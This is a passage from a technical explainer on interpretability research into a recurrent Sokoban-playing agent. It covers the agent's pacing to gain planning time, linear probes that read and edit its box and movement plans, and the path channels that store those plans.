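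A better test compares cycles with the state of the plan. The researchers used a probe, a simple model that predicts from the hidden state which way the agent will next push a box off each square. They measured its accuracy by F1 score, which combines the share of predicted pushes that are right with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. The F1 score averaged 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at other times.

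Plans improve over the first few steps of any level, so early moments would have poorer plans whether or not the agent was pacing. To control for this, the researchers took the comparison moments from levels where the agent was not in a cycle, with the same distribution of time steps. The difference of 17 points is therefore not just an effect of cycles coming early. The agent tends to pace on levels where its plan is worse than usual for that time step, which must be true if the habit is selective.

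However, F1 measures how well the decoded plan matches the agent's later actions, not how good the plan is. A low score means that either the hidden state does not yet determine the later pushes or the probe can't decode them.

The plan also improves faster during cycles. F1 rose by 0.96 percentage points per step in cycles and 0.60 elsewhere, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares in cycles and 1.37 elsewhere. Another version of the FAR.AI paper gives larger F1 gains of 1.40 and 0.84 points, in nearly the same ratio. In their later paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues cite this faster improvement as a sign that the agent seeks extra computation when it needs it.

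A plan with an F1 of 51% has more room to improve than one with 68%. The first gains 0.96 points per step and the second 0.60, so each closes about 2% of its remaining distance from a perfect score per step. Relative to what is left to improve, a step spent pacing therefore does no more for the plan, on average, than any other step. The comparison does show that the network keeps improving its plan while the agent walks in circles, which is all the delay explanation requires.

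### Replacing the walk with time

If the agent moves in cycles to gain time, giving it time in another way should make the cycles unnecessary. The researchers gave the network up to six thinking steps at the start of each level and counted the cycles in the agent's first five moves. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of them. The count covers all levels, including those where the agent had not paced before, so the 75% reduction already accounts for any new cycles that the thinking steps caused. If the agent cycled only because it was bad at moving around, the thinking steps should not have reduced the cycles.

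Taufeeque and colleagues also intervened on cycles that occurred anywhere in a level. Just before a cycle of N steps, they paused the game for N thinking steps. They report that 82.39% of the cycles disappeared, and take this as confirmation that the network uses cycles to form a plan.

The 82% figure is less impressive than it looks. Every case was included because a cycle had occurred there, so the intervention could remove cycles but not add any. Some cycles probably depend on a near-tie between two moves, which almost any disturbance of the hidden state would break. It would help to know how many cycles a random disturbance of similar size removes.

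In at least 60% of levels, when the cycle was replaced with an equal amount of thinking time, the agent stood still and then spent at least 30 steps going through the same game states as it had after the original cycle. That is nearly the length of a typical solution, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to leave so much of the play unchanged. In these levels, walking the cycle had practically the same effect on later moves as standing still for the same number of steps, so the walk only gave the agent more time.

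In the other levels, up to 40% of them, the paths separated sooner. This isn't necessarily evidence against the delay explanation. The network's input shows the player in several positions during a cycle but only one during thinking steps, so the hidden states differ even after the same number of updates. Sokoban levels also often allow several equally good orders of moves.

### Delay or indecision?

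Given these results, most early cycles are unlikely to be simple walking errors. But the agent could also be dithering. While its plan is unfinished, the hidden state may point to one direction on one step and the opposite direction on the next, so the agent wanders until the plan settles. Dithering would happen early, when plans are poor, and would stop if the network had time to finish its plan first. The extra time would also improve play, even if training had never reinforced the delay for that reason.

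The agent sometimes paces at the start of a level. In one small level built by the researchers, there is one box next to a target and the agent has two equally good routes. It walks three steps along the right-hand route, returns to the start and takes the left-hand one. This is a six-step cycle by the researchers' definition, but the agent has nothing to gain from it.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence on whether the agents are delaying or just moving aimlessly. The researchers trained new agents that had a no-op action with a smaller penalty than a move. If the delay had no value, training should have taught these agents to act sooner. Instead, they used no-ops in place of many of the steps they would otherwise have spent walking in cycles, and the total number of cycle steps, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant. The agents still delayed but incurred a smaller penalty,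 which is hard to explain if cycles are only a by-product of poor navigation.

The constant total is slightly surprising, because an agent that weighed waiting against the time penalty should have waited longer when the penalty was lower. Perhaps the delay depends mainly on how long a plan takes to settle, and waiting longer helps little. That would also fit the finding that the benefit of thinking steps levels off after about six.

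The retrained agents were not very good players, however. They solved 60–70% of levels, and the original agent does better than that even on medium ones. Once a level is lost, an agent loses the least reward by choosing the no-op until the time limit. Some of the switch from walking to waiting could therefore come from the many levels these agents lost, where there was nothing left to plan. The experiment supports the delay explanation, but counts restricted to the first few steps, from agents as strong as the original, would support it better.

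### In what sense is it deliberate?

Several other observations limit how much purpose we should read into pacing. Plan quality differs only on average. The agent often paces with a fairly good plan and often sets off with a poor one, so a poor plan does not reliably trigger a cycle. The original agent also circles after it has made a level unsolvable. At that point there may be no positive reward left, and every move carries the same penalty, so training does little to favour one move over another. These cycles mostly come later in a level and need a different explanation from the early ones.

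The researchers also trained a probe to detect from the hidden state whether the agent is currently in a cycle, but its F1 was only 31%. A probe that always predicted a cycle would score 12.8%, which implies that the agent was in a cycle on about 7% of the steps tested. The trained probe found only a weak signal, and the researchers take this to suggest that the network doesn't represent whether it is pacing.

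This result is weaker evidence about pacing at the start of a level than it seems. According to the description of the training data, the probes were trained on play from hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each level because the network might still be forming its strategy then. Most pacing begins in those steps. If the pacing probe used the same data, it was trained mainly on later cycles, many of which may have happened on levels that were already lost. A linear probe could also miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

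In one sense, a behaviour is deliberate if it exists because of what it achieves. Thorns are for defence in this sense, though the plant has no idea of defence. The substitution tests and the retrained agents make it fairly likely that early pacing is deliberate in this way, because the extra time is useful and training preserved the pacing even though extra steps reduce reward. The pacing may well have begun as dithering. An agent that wandered while its plan was unfinished would have solved some levels that a more decisive agent made unsolvable, and training could then have reinforced the wandering on the levels where it helped.

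A stronger claim is that the network detects that its plan is unfinished and paces for that reason. The lower plan quality at the start of cycles is consistent with this, but it is only a correlation. Taufeeque and colleagues later traced in the weights how the network builds, prunes and chooses routes, but they describe no mechanism that triggers a pause. The agent could pace without one if the hidden state does not strongly favour any move until a route is complete.

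These experiments don't show that the agent deliberates in the everyday sense, which would mean representing the benefit of more time and weighing it against the step penalty. Researchers could test the middle possibility by damaging a finished plan in the hidden state halfway through a level and seeing whether the agent starts to pace again. To do this, they need to be able to read and change the plan.

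## Probing experiments: reading and changing the agent's plan

Both later groups looked for a plan in the network's hidden state. They trained probes to predict what will happen at a square of the board from the activations there. Then they used the same probes to write a different prediction into the activations and checked whether the agent followed it.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of a network whose own weights no longer change. Suppose the network holds a list of numbers $g$ at one square, and the probe has to choose among several answers. For each answer $k$, the probe has a list of weights $w_k$, as long as $g$, and computes the score

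$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

usually plus a constant. In other words, it multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, then predicts the answer with the highest score. To train a probe, researchers run the agent through thousands of levels, record the activations and what happened later, and adjust the weights until the scores match the outcomes.

Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple. A weighted sum of a few dozen numbers can't solve a Sokoban level, so if it predicts a push thirty moves ahead, the agent's network must already have done most of the computation behind that prediction. A large neural network used as the probe might solve the level itself, so its success would reveal little about the agent.

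Even a very accurate probe does not show that the agent uses the information the probe decodes. A listener can judge a car's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the noise does not slow the car. Similarly, the hidden state could contain a forecast of future pushes as a by-product, while the agent's moves depend on other activations.

### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues expected a convolutional network to plan square by square, because each number in its hidden state corresponds to one square and what happens on a Sokoban square depends on its neighbours. They probed for two concepts. The *agent approach direction* of a square is the side from which the agent will next step onto it. The *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right, and never, meaning the event won't happen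 again in this level.

Here is a small example, with A for the agent, B for a box and T for a target:

```
Board        Agent's steps    Box pushes

. . T .      . . . .          . . . .
A B . .      . → ↑ .          . → ↑ .
. . . .      . ↓ → .          . . . .
```

The agent moves right, down, right and up. The first move pushes the box one square to the right. The agent then walks underneath the box and pushes it up onto the target. In the middle drawing, an arrow shows which way the agent is moving when it enters a square, so a right arrow means it enters from the left. A dot means the agent never enters the square. In the drawing on the right, an arrow shows which way the box leaves a square, and a dot means the box never leaves it.

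The correct answers change during a level. After the first move, the right-pointing arrow on the box's starting square disappears from both drawings, because the agent will not enter that square again or push a box off it. The answers also depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can fill them in only after the level ends. The probe therefore has to predict the agent's future behaviour, including its mistakes.

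Taufeeque and colleagues adopted this square-by-square method for the FAR.AI network, but their probe predicts which way the agent will *leave* a square. In the example, the direction for the square where the box starts is then down instead of right. Bush and colleagues also tried this version and found it moderately harder to decode from a single square.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plan takes a more obvious form, a list of the next moves in order. They trained larger probes, which read a layer's whole cell state, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes given just the board, so the network probably doesn't store such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

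A map of arrows contains less than a full plan. The arrows along one box's route show the order of the pushes on that route, but not which box goes first. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that an agent also needs the order of the boxes and a path from where it stands to the next one. On level 18, described earlier, the agent without thinking time failed only because it pushed the boxes in the wrong order. The arrows for the agent's own steps provide some of the missing information, and the FAR.AI group trained another probe to predict which box the agent will move next. The map also has only one arrow per concept on each square, so it leaves out the later of two pushes from the same square.

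### How much the probes can read

The Cambridge-led group trained its probes on 3,000 unfiltered levels and tested them on 1,000 others. A *1×1 probe* takes as input the 32 numbers in one layer's cell state at the square it makes a prediction for, and has 160 weights. A *3×3 probe* also uses the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. The researchers also trained baseline probes of both sizes that used the symbols on the board instead of the activations.

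Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because the right answer for box pushes is "never" on about nine squares in ten. Bush and colleagues therefore computed an F1 score for each of the five answers and gave all five equal weight. Averaging their published scores gives these results, in percent:

| What the probe reads | Agent, 1×1 | Agent, 3×3 | Box, 1×1 | Box, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board only | 23 | 46 | 25 | 52 |
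| Layer 1 | 80 | 88 | 87 | 94 |
| Layer 2 | 86 | 89 | 93 | 95 |
| Layer 3 | 85 | 90 | 87 | 94 |

The 1×1 probes show that the network stores most of its forecast for a square at the matching position in its grid. Adding the eight neighbours doubles the baseline's score but raises the other scores much less. In layers 1 and 3, however, the larger probe removes about half of the remaining error for box pushes, so some of the information about a square is probably stored at neighbouring positions. All three layers contain the forecast, and Bush and colleagues suggest that each one refines the same plan.

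The baseline is weak because its probe receives only one symbol, which can show whether a square is a wall but gives no information about the rest of the level. The comparison shows that the answers aren't obvious from the square alone, but the probes' small size is better evidence that the forecast comes from the network rather than the probes.

The network could also have stored something simpler, such as which squares a box will cross, without the direction. When Bush and colleagues probed just for whether a box would cross each square, the scores were only slightly higher than when the probes also had to predict the direction. The gap should have been much larger if the network had stored only the squares.

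FAR.AI's probes read both the cell state and the output at a square, usually from all three layers at once. In tests on 1,000 medium levels, the F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the test levels were harder and FAR.AI pooled all the answers before computing F1. But box pushes were easier to predict than the agent's steps in both networks.

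One likely reason is that the agent often has several equally short ways to walk from one box to the next, so it can leave its exact steps undecided until late. The decoded plans in the Cambridge-led study fit this explanation, since the overall shape of the path is usually right and the mistakes are mostly in the agent's steps when it is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly plans routes for boxes and adds its own movements where necessary.

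FAR.AI also found that the box-direction probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution of an unfiltered training level is 30 steps long, so forecasts this far ahead come from unusually long attempts. The 90% figure is the share of actual box moves that the probe predicted, so a probe that predicted too many moves would also score well. Overprediction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probe's F1 score, which also penalizes predicted moves that never happen, was 86.4%.

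This result is hard to reconcile with an agent that only reacts to the current board, because such an agent would not need to store where a box will go in 50 steps. An agent following the rule of thumb discussed earlier, marking dangerous squares and then pushing the nearest box, would not need these forecasts either.

### Watching a plan form

To see how the forecasts develop, Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels. This gave the network 15 extra ticks, and they read the forecast after each one. The F1 score rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts and in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same improvement in FAR.AI's network, where the forecast routes also became longer. The forecasts improved even between the three ticks of a single step.

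Part of the rise could come from how the probes were trained. Both groups trained them on states from ordinary play, and FAR.AI's training data left out the opening steps. The activations at the start of a level may store the same plan in a slightly different form, which the probes decode less accurately. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the agent also solves more levels after the extra ticks, and a change of format alone would not cause that.

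The decoded arrows also suggest how the network builds its plan. In Bush and colleagues' drawings, short chains of arrows appear at boxes and lengthen towards the targets, while others appear at targets and lengthen backwards towards the boxes. When two chains meet, they form a complete route. Several chains can grow during the same tick, as expected of a convolutional network, which updates every square at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a method that searches from the start and the goal at the same time so that the two searches can meet.

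Some drawings show the plan changing before the agent acts on it. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a corridor to the nearest target. If the agent pushed the box into the corridor, the box would block the agent's way to the far side, where it would have to stand for the next push. Within a few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route around the corridor. In another level, the arrows initially lead two boxes to the same target, but one of them can't reach any other target. The arrows then lead the other box to a different target.

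Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to a different route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of five. They suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them. If the agent regularly compared the available routes by length, its plan should have changed in the other two examples as well, so these results are better evidence that it repairs blocked plans than that it compares good ones.

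In another test, Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board. Arrows still connected boxes to targets, so the network does not need the agent's position to start planning a box's route. In some of these levels, the plan later faded, and the paper does not explain why.

The paper shows five selected examples of each pattern, all from levels that the researchers built by hand to make the plans easy to see. The plans come from different layers in different examples. The researchers call this evidence qualitative. It shows that the network can build and revise routes in these ways, but not how often it does so on ordinary levels.

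Another experiment links backward growth to success more firmly because it includes a count. Bush and colleagues built levels with a corridor that has only one entrance. One target is on the entrance square with a box beside it, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent can score a point immediately by pushing the near box onto the near target, but this blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve the level, the agent has to push the near box out of the way first.

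The researchers varied the length of the corridor and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none for corridors of two squares, one for six, two for ten and three for fourteen. Each thinking step, which is three ticks, therefore let the agent handle about four more squares, roughly what we would expect if a path grew by one square or slightly more per tick.

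The decoded plans in five of the longest levels match this. At first, the arrows show the agent stepping straight into the near box and plugging the corridor. During the thinking steps, a path for the agent grows backwards from the far box. When this path reaches the entrance, the first arrow changes so that the agent pushes the near box aside. The probe decodes a path of future steps from the corridor squares, which favors this account over one in which the network spreads danger marks along the corridor, a process that would also take longer in longer corridors.

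### Forcing the agent to take a longer route

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. The weights $w_k$ that a 1×1 probe uses to recognize an answer also point in the direction in which the activations would have to move to make that answer more likely. So the researchers added them to the cell state $g$ at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

The researchers built two sets of levels in which the agent normally takes a short route but could take a longer one. In the *Agent-Shortcut* levels, the agent can walk to the part of the board with the boxes and targets by a short or a long route. In the *Box-Shortcut* levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Each set has 25 designs, which the researchers rotated and reflected to make 200 levels. The versions of a design are not independent,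 so the effective sample is smaller than 200, but they are not exact duplicates either, because the network has separate weights for different directions.

The edit had two parts. On every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had stepped onto it, or had pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers repeated everything with random vectors of similar size. They used five trained and five random probes, and the table shows the average success rates in percent, with standard deviations for the random ones:

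| Layer edited | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The agent-route edits at layer 3 worked almost every time, but the control results make this less impressive. The five random probes succeeded on an average of 27.8% of the levels, with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of them must have succeeded on about 70%. A random vector has no meaning to the network, so it should not be able to steer the agent towards a particular route. But it could disturb the activations at the short route's squares so badly that the agent avoids them, leaving only the long route.

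Another experiment suggests the same thing. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and edited only the long route, success rates fell for both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares. The drop could also mean that some of the original success came from disrupting the short route. Disruption can't explain all of that success, though, because the trained vectors still did far better than the random ones and gave nearly the same result with all five probes.

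The box-route result at layer 3 is lower but more convincing. Trained vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with only 4.1% for random ones. The direction edit also covered only the square where the box started, so the agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. In the published examples, the decoded arrows fill in along the whole route, as we would expect from a planner when someone changes the beginning of its plan.

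The strength of an edit also matters. Multiplying the vectors by a small number had little effect, and multiplying them by a large one made the edits fail, probably because the activations no longer resembled any that occur in play. Editing more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak but hurt when they were strong.

All these edits made the agent play worse, which simply damaging the network could also have done, so Bush and colleagues tried to make it play better. They built 200 more levels with a plugged corridor like the one described above. The agent solved most of them when given thinking time but none without it. They then gave it no thinking time but added to its plan a single arrow that either led the agent into the corridor or directed the near box out of the way. When they edited a suitable layer at a suitable strength, the agent solved many levels that it had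 always failed without thinking time.

This is some of the best evidence that the agent uses the decoded plan. Random damage is unlikely to improve play, and the arrow supplied the information that the network would otherwise have needed several more steps to compute. The effect also depended on the layer. In layer 2, the agent arrow worked well, but the box arrow did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow was much more effective than the agent arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned movements in or just after layer 2, and that layer 3 still updates the box routes but no longer checks for them.

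### The smallest edit that changes the forecast

Taufeeque and colleagues first tried plain addition as well, but in FAR.AI's network it made the agent choose moves at random. They switched to an edit that changes the activations as little as possible. Let $h$ be the activations, $p$ the probe's weights for the desired answer, and $a$ the score that the answer should reach. The edited activations are

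$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\; a - h \cdot p)}{|p|^2}.$$

The formula leaves the activations unchanged if their present score $h \cdot p$ is already at least $a$. Otherwise, it moves them along $p$, which is the shortest way to a higher score, until the score reaches $a$.

Take two activations, $h = (1, 2)$, with $p = (3, 4)$ and $a = 30$. The present score is $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 4 = 11$, so it is 19 short. Since $|p|^2 = 9 + 16 = 25$, the edit adds $19/25 = 0.76$ times $p$:

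$$h' = (1 + 0.76 \times 3,\; 2 + 0.76 \times 4) = (3.28,\; 5.04).$$

The new score is $3 \times 3.28 + 4 \times 5.04 = 30$, as intended. Plain addition would give $(4, 6)$, which scores 36. The overshoot is small here, but plain addition makes the same change wherever the activations start. From $(5, 5)$, where the score is already 35, it would move the activations to $(8, 9)$ and raise the score to 60, while the minimal edit would leave them unchanged. From $(-5, -5)$, plain addition would only raise the score from −35 to −10, and the probe might still predict something else.

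The difference between plain addition and the minimal edit grows when researchers repeat an edit. Plain addition raises the score by another 25 each time, aside from any changes the network makes to the activations between edits, while the minimal edit only restores what the score has lost since the last edit.

The FAR.AI group tested its edits on about 8,000 moments from ordinary play on medium levels. At each moment, it changed the forecast to a different move from the one the agent was about to make, then checked whether the agent made the new move. Edits to box directions succeeded 49.3% of the time on average, and edits to agent directions succeeded 7.1% of the time. The "best-case" scores were 82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for agent directions.

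The best-case score counts a moment as a success if the edit can cause at least one alternative move. The agent has four moves, so each moment has three alternatives, and the average therefore covers 24,000 trials while the best case covers 8,000 moments. The best-case score is useful because some alternatives make no sense. For instance, if there is a wall on the agent's left, its failure to move left is weak evidence about whether it uses its plan. But the score is also lenient, since a moment counts as a success even if the edit fails for two of the three alternatives.

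Edits to agent directions rarely worked. An average of 7.1% of alternatives succeeded, or 0.21 of the three available at each moment. At least one succeeded at 20.7% of moments, so hardly any moments had two successes. For box directions, about one and a half of the three alternatives worked on average, and none worked at 17.5% of moments.

Taufeeque and colleagues take the box-direction result as conclusive evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it. For box routes, this seems right, especially together with the experiments by Bush and colleagues, which checked whether the agent followed a whole route to a solution. Those experiments used artificial levels, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues used thousands of ordinary positions but looked only at the next move.

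The agent does not always keep to an edited plan. In a nearly empty level, the FAR.AI researchers used box directions to lead the agent along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped editing, the network formed a shorter route and the agent took it. An earlier version of the paper reports that this usually happens when the imposed plan is worse than an alternative. So the network keeps revising its plan while it plays.

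### Why the studies disagree about the agent's own steps

The two studies agree fairly well about boxes but not about the agent's steps. Edits to the agent's direction succeeded 98.8% of the time in one study and at most 20.7% in the other. Several explanations for this gap are more likely than the difference between the networks.

The design of the levels probably matters most. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent has to walk a long way before it reaches any box, so it can rely only on a plan for its own steps. FAR.AI ran its tests at moments from normal play, when the agent is often pushing a box or about to push one. In their later paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent's directions affect its behaviour only when it is not pushing a box, and that they did not restrict their tests to such moments.

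Results on FAR.AI's toy levels support this explanation. In the small level described earlier, with one box beside a target and two equally good ways to reach it, the researchers edited the agent's directions on the first step only, and the agent took whichever path they had chosen. This kind of edit usually failed on medium levels, but it worked in the same network when the choice of path did not depend on the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent follows its box directions when it has them and uses its own directions as secondary guidance.

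The edits also differed in strength. Bush and colleagues marked all the squares of the short route as "never" on every step, so the network could not restore its original plan. FAR.AI made the smallest change that would alter the forecast and looked at the next move. If the network plans the agent's path mostly by avoiding squares, as Bush and colleagues suspect, an edit that only adds a direction will often be too weak. Since random vectors sometimes worked in the Agent-Shortcut levels, the 98.8% probably overstates how much control the probe's directions have by themselves.

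How each study defined the agent's direction could also matter, though less. Bush and colleagues edited the direction from which the agent enters a square, while FAR.AI edited the direction in which it leaves. The entry direction is easier to decode, and it is closer to how Sokoban works, because the agent pushes a box by stepping onto the box's square.

No experiment has tested any of this by varying one factor at a time. Researchers could try FAR.AI's minimal edit on the Agent-Shortcut levels, or repeat its test on medium levels only at moments when the agent is walking freely.

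The probes may also be part of the problem. A probe learns to use any activation that helps it predict, whether or not the agent uses that activation. Some of the weights in $p$ can therefore belong to activations that only correlate with the plan, and changing those activations does not help change the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues later edited individual channels directly, and the best-case score for the agent's movements rose from 20.7% to 53.2%.

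## Channel analysis: where the plan is stored

FAR.AI's box-direction probe combines 192 activations to predict what will happen on one square. Taufeeque and colleagues later showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that single channels of the same network, which they call *path channels*, represent future moves. Anyone who knows which channel to look at can therefore read a route from the raw activations without a probe. If a channel for "box down" is strongly active at a square, the agent will later push a box down from that square.

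### Reading a channel

The researchers name each channel by its layer, activation type and number. They count layers from 0, so L1H17 is channel 17 of the output $h$ in the middle layer. L1C17 would be the cell state of the same channel, and the letters I, J, F and O stand for its candidate, input gate, forget gate and output gate. In their earlier paper, they count layers from 1 and write C for any channel, so L3C29 there is the same channel as L2H29 here.

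Some channels, such as L1H17 for box-down moves, signal a move with a strongly negative value instead of a positive one. Most channels are also slightly offset from the board, so the activation for one square appears at a neighbouring square. To find each channel's offset, the researchers shifted their map of the board and future moves by up to two squares in each direction, fitted a linear regression at each of the 25 positions, and kept the position that predicted the channel best. In their table, 25 of the 96 channels line up exactly, and nearly all the others are one square too high, one too far left, or both.

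The encoder may cause the shifts, since its 4-by-4 kernels have no central square. The shifts probably hindered FAR.AI's earlier probes, which read every activation at a single position and so received information about several squares.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the same paper, sort all 96 channels into seven groups:

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation marks |
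|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A square from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | A square from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, at the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, on every square |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
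| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Of the twenty box channels, three are for up, five for left, and six each for down and right. Nine of the twenty are in the first layer and four in the last, whereas all eight next-action channels are in the last layer, where the network produces its move.

### From a box's route to the agent's next move

Suppose a box has to go down. The information passes through four channels, one from each stage:

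| Stage | Channel for "down" |
|---|---|
| Box path | L1H17 |
| Agent path | L1H18 |
| Grid next action | L2H4 |
| Pooled next action | L2H8 |

To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it. The weights from L1H17 to L1H18 therefore copy the box's path one square higher. They also turn negative activations into positive ones, which is possible because this network's output gate can be negative. For illustration, suppose the negative signal from L1H17 produces a cell state of −0.9 and an output gate of −0.8. The output is then $-0.8 \times \tanh(-0.9) \approx 0.57$.

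Besides copying, the agent channels have weights that lengthen a path, and these fill in the agent's walk to the box. The lengthening stops at box squares and at the agent. Together, the agent channels hold the agent's whole route, both walking and pushing.

The network then has to pick out the one move to make now, which it does partly by subtracting the box's planned moves from the agent's. Suppose the agent is in row 1 with a box below it in row 2, and the plan is to push the box down three times. The box will move down from rows 2, 3 and 4, and the agent from rows 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the box's squares from the agent's cancels rows 2 and 3, makes row 4 negative, and leaves only row 1, where the agent is standing, positive. Another channel, L2H27, marks the agent's position on the first tick and helps isolate this square. The agent channels for the other three directions suppress the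 "down" channel, which keeps it from activating for a move in a different direction.

By the second tick, the grid-next-action channel for "down" is strongly active at the agent's square. The pooling mechanism takes the maximum over the board and passes it to L2H8, which is active on every square by the third tick. The final part of the network reads the move from L2H8. A change to a box's route on the last tick therefore probably comes too late to affect the current move, but it can still affect the next one.

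A single label also doesn't fully describe L2H27, which marks the agent on the first tick but is the pooled-next-action channel for "left" on the last tick.

### Two moves on one square

Earlier probes predicted only the next push from each square, but a plan sometimes needs two pushes from the same square. For example, one box may have to cross a square going right, and another may later have to turn downward there. If both moves were equally active at the same time, the agent might make the wrong one first.

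The network stores near and distant moves in different channels. *Short-term* channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and *long-term* channels cover about 10 to 50. Eight movement channels are classified as long-term, seven for boxes and one for the agent. A channel's AUC measures how well it predicts moves. It is the chance that the channel is more active on a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than on one where it won't. Short-term box channels score above 95% for the next 10 steps, and the long-term channels approach or exceed that for later moves.

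A channel with an AUC of 95% can still be active on quite a few wrong squares, because boxes only ever leave about one square in ten. The AUC shows that the channel contains information about the route, but doesn't guarantee that its activity marks the route cleanly.

In the example with two boxes, the handover works as follows:

1. Before the first push, L0H9 (short-term right) and L0H14 (long-term down) are both active at the square.
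2. L0H14 already sends a signal to L1H17 (short-term down), but L0H9 keeps the input gate of L1H17 nearly closed, so L1H17 stays inactive.
3. The agent pushes the first box right. When the new board arrives, the encoder's response to the new positions cancels the move that the agent has just made, and L0H9 falls silent.
4. The input gate opens, the signal from L0H14 gets through, and L1H17 becomes active. "Down" is now the next move from that square.

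Averaging the activations over many squares where this happened showed the same sequence. The long-term channels for down, left and right fade after the handover, but the one for up doesn't, so the division of roles between channels isn't perfectly regular.

These two stores let the network keep a next move separate from a later one, but they don't explain how it orders the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues observe that the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps, but they don't explain how or when the network switches. This is a large gap in the explanation of the plan, because the order of the boxes decided whether the agent solved level 18, described earlier. The group's earlier paper reports that a probe can predict the next box fairly well, with an F1 of 74.2%, but that editing the network through that probe changed the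 agent's choice at no more than 15.1% of moments.

### Erasing what the channels carry over

If the path channels store the plan, the agent should perform worse when those channels lose the information they carried over from earlier moves. To test this, the researchers ran the network on the previous board from an empty state, for one move's worth of computation, and used the result to replace the activations in a chosen group of channels. Those channels then contained only what the network can compute in a single move.

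| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% ± 2.8 |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% ± 2.4 |

The last row controls for the number of channels erased, since erasing 59 channels could do more damage than erasing 37 just because there are more of them. With equal numbers, erasing path channels still did about four times as much damage.

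The random subset also shows that the path channels aren't just redundant. It contains 63% of them and accounts for 72% of the loss, so the 22 channels left intact compensated little for the rest.

The paper reports each drop as a percentage of the original solve rate. If that rate was the usual 77% or so, the network without its path memory solves about a third of medium levels. That is far worse than FAR.AI's ResNet, which never had any memory and solves 59.4%. The 57.6% drop is therefore better evidence of how much this network depends on its memory than of how much memory the levels require. Some of the drop may also come from a conflict between the freshly started plan in the erased channels and results elsewhere in the network that are still based on the old plan.

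Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the 10.5% fall occurs because the other channels keep some state for rules of thumb for choosing moves. One of them, the entity channel L1H10, marks targets. The researchers describe it in their notes as "very important" because disabling it changed what happened on 18 of 20 levels.

### Editing single channels

The researchers also edited the channels directly to make the agent choose a different move. They used 10,000 moments from play on Boxoban levels and counted an edit as successful if it could cause any alternative move. This measure is comparable to the best-case score for the probes.

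| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Grid next action | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box movement | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent movement | 53.2% ± 2.1 |

The near-perfect scores at the top confirm the last steps from plan to action, but they are not evidence of planning, because any agent must represent its chosen move somewhere just before making it, and changing that representation should change the move. The 86.3% for box channels is more informative because those channels represent where a box will go, which the network must still convert into a move for the agent.

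For boxes, editing channels succeeded only slightly more often than editing through probes, which had succeeded at 82.5% of moments. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. For the agent's own movements, the improvement from 20.7% to 53.2% is too large to be chance. The 53.2% probably still understates the influence of the agent channels, because this test also included moments when the agent was pushing a box.

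Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the advantage of channels to the fact that probes, as described earlier, also give weight to activations that merely correlate with the plan. A possible example is L1H19, which their notes describe as a box-down channel but mark "follower?", meaning that it may only copy a plan made elsewhere. Editing by channel also lets the researchers correct for each channel's shift, which an edit at a single position can't do. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

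### Would other features be clearer?

It is somewhat surprising that single channels have readable meanings, because in many neural networks one unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers separate these using *sparse autoencoders*, which are second networks that learn to rebuild the activations from a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. They hope that each feature will stand for one thing.

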